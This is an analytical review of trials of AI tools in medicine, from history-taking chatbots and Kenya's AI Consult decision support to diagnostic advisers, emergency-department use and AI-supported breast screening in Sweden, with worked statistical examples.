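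Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians who watched every chat never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. It suggests that a chatbot can collect a history under supervision, but not that patients understand their illness better afterwards.

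Symptom checkers usually ask a series of questions, so the user doesn't have to guess what is relevant. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues of how people's intentions and the care they got changed after they used an AI checker. People became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Before-and-after changes are weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, but the result shows that poor communication is not inevitable when patients use AI.

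### A trial of AI Consult in Kenya

Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information than patients do. When a clinician finishes a section of a patient's electronic record, AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, sends the text to GPT-4o without the clinician having to ask a question. It then displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge.

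*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a trial of the tool at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

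Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The unadjusted odds ratio was about 1.08, which slightly favors the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favors AI, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) is compatible with no effect.

Crude and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the groups treat different mixes of patients. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

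| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI patients do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them went to the clinic with sicker patients. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 AI patients and 401 control patients, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The individual estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain.

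The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it can't show much when only about 2% of treatments fail. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval for the odds ratio just excludes a benefit that large, but it doesn't exclude a reduction of a quarter, which would prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take between four and five times as many patients, or roughly 40,000. For deaths and hospital stays, Agweyu and colleagues put the number at more than 100,000.

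A separate estimate of the effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A reduction of 13 per 1,000 would more than halve the control group's failure rate, so I find the paper's conclusion that any benefit is "probably modest" slightly too firm. The trial also had too few patients to rule out rare harms, although independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious events to the tool.

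### Better notes and fewer recorded errors

Other results favored AI more clearly. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Prescribing is a more direct measure of care, and it did not clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, officers made the correct decision about antibiotics for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

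Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had already found fewer errors with the same tool. Their study covered 39,849 visits to Penda clinics in early 2025, again with clinicians randomly assigned. Physicians who did not know about AI Consult rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

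Most errors in primary care probably don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, a drop of 5.5 percentage points. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without AI made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. Yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure, perhaps because many common illnesses get better on their own.

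If failures fell by the same 16% as diagnostic errors, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a drop the later trial was far too small to detect. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Alerts that clinicians did not follow

A correct warning has no effect if the clinician ignores it. In the later trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions about the advice justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). Officers did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases, so there were at least 521 of these in which the panel did not consider their decision justified.

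Korom and colleagues measured the effect of the alerts by running the software silently for clinicians without access and recording the alerts it would have shown. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so bad advice was not the main reason the difference was small.

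Part of the problem was that some clinicians completed the record after sending the patient to collect medicine, so the warning came too late. The tool had also become slow when many people used it at once, and Penda rebuilt parts of it to bring the average response time under three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it found that quick replies mattered more for this use than the better answers of a slower reasoning model.

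Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left problems unresolved compared with their peers. After that, clinicians acted on more alerts, and the difference in errors between the groups grew. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching probably won't get the full 16% reduction in diagnostic errors. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary use.

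### Doctors with a diagnostic adviser

When a clinician gets advice on a diagnosis, the change in accuracy depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad:

$$\Delta = w\,a - v\,b$$

Here $w$ is the share of cases that the clinician would get wrong alone and the tool gets right, and $a$ is the chance that the clinician accepts the tool's correct advice in those cases. Similarly, $v$ is the share of cases that the clinician would get right alone and the tool gets wrong, and $b$ is the chance that the tool's wrong advice changes the clinician's mind in those cases.

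Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a tool in 80%. Only the tool is right in 20% of cases ($w$), and only the doctor is right in 10% ($v$). If the doctor accepts the tool's advice in half of each group, the doctor's accuracy rises to 75%, which is still below the tool's. If the doctor instead accepts the advice in 90% of the cases where only the tool is right and 10% of the cases where only the doctor is right, accuracy reaches 87%, higher than either alone.

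Trials differ on whether people using a model diagnose more accurately than the model alone. *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a study in which GPT-4 alone diagnosed complex cases better than doctors who consulted it. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both the model alone and students with conventional resources. They took longer than the students with conventional resources, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287.

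ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Kremer and colleagues, found that a tool for the same specialty saved practicing doctors time but did not improve their accuracy. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked on three published cases of rare disease. Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that the European Union has certified for medical use. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah.

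| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) presents the trial as a case of strong AI ability failing to improve human decisions. But Prof. Valmed alone also got only 33.3% of its first diagnoses right, so it did not have better answers that the doctors failed to use. The doctors were right 22.2% of the time before consulting it, and the control group improved just as much with its usual resources.

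The trial is sound evidence that doctors diagnosed these cases faster with the tool, but three rare diseases are too few to support a general claim about AI in rheumatology. More worryingly, doctors with the tool were 57% confident on average but 33% accurate. The control group was also overconfident, so AI was not the only cause. Still, a doctor who reaches a wrong answer in half the time and feels sure of it may be less likely to look further.

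### Tools that doctors stop opening

The doctors in these trials had set aside time to use the tool, but emergency doctors may not have that time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two emergency units, only one of which had SHAKED.

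Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor opened the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

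Yesil plausibly blames tiredness for the decline, but the reported figures don't separate tiredness from other changes during a shift, such as busier periods or fewer new patients near the end. Tiredness also wouldn't explain why use fell from week to week, which looks more like the novelty wearing off. Doctors were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they may have learned where it helped.

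Clinicians sometimes keep using these systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior physicians used a language model every day and five stopped after trying it. The pilot did not measure patient outcomes, and daily use by such a small group may not last. Taken together, these studies mean that a hospital can't estimate a tool's benefit by multiplying its accuracy by the number of patients.

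### A screening trial where AI did help

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden is one of the clearest successes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the full results of a randomized trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

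Of all the cancers found at screening or before the next screening, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. That reduction would result if 88% of scans were read once instead of twice.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If the control group had 74 cancers found at screening and 26 between screenings, the trial's percentages imply that an AI group of the same size would have about 95 and 23. AI would therefore find 21 more cancers at screening, but only three fewer would be diagnosed between screenings. Some of the other 18 would have been found at a later screening, when they might have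 been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish between these possibilities.

The result carried over partly because the software did the same task in the clinic as in earlier testing. Trained staff took the standard image it received, so patients didn't have to decide what to mention. But doing the same task is not enough for results to carry over. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays, which are also standard images, in which radiologists with AI did no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

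I think much of the difference came from how the Swedish clinics used the score. The score determined how many radiologists read each scan, so reducing their work did not depend on a doctor choosing to open a tool or accept its advice. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, which was already part of their job. Clinics that work differently may not get the same benefit. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.
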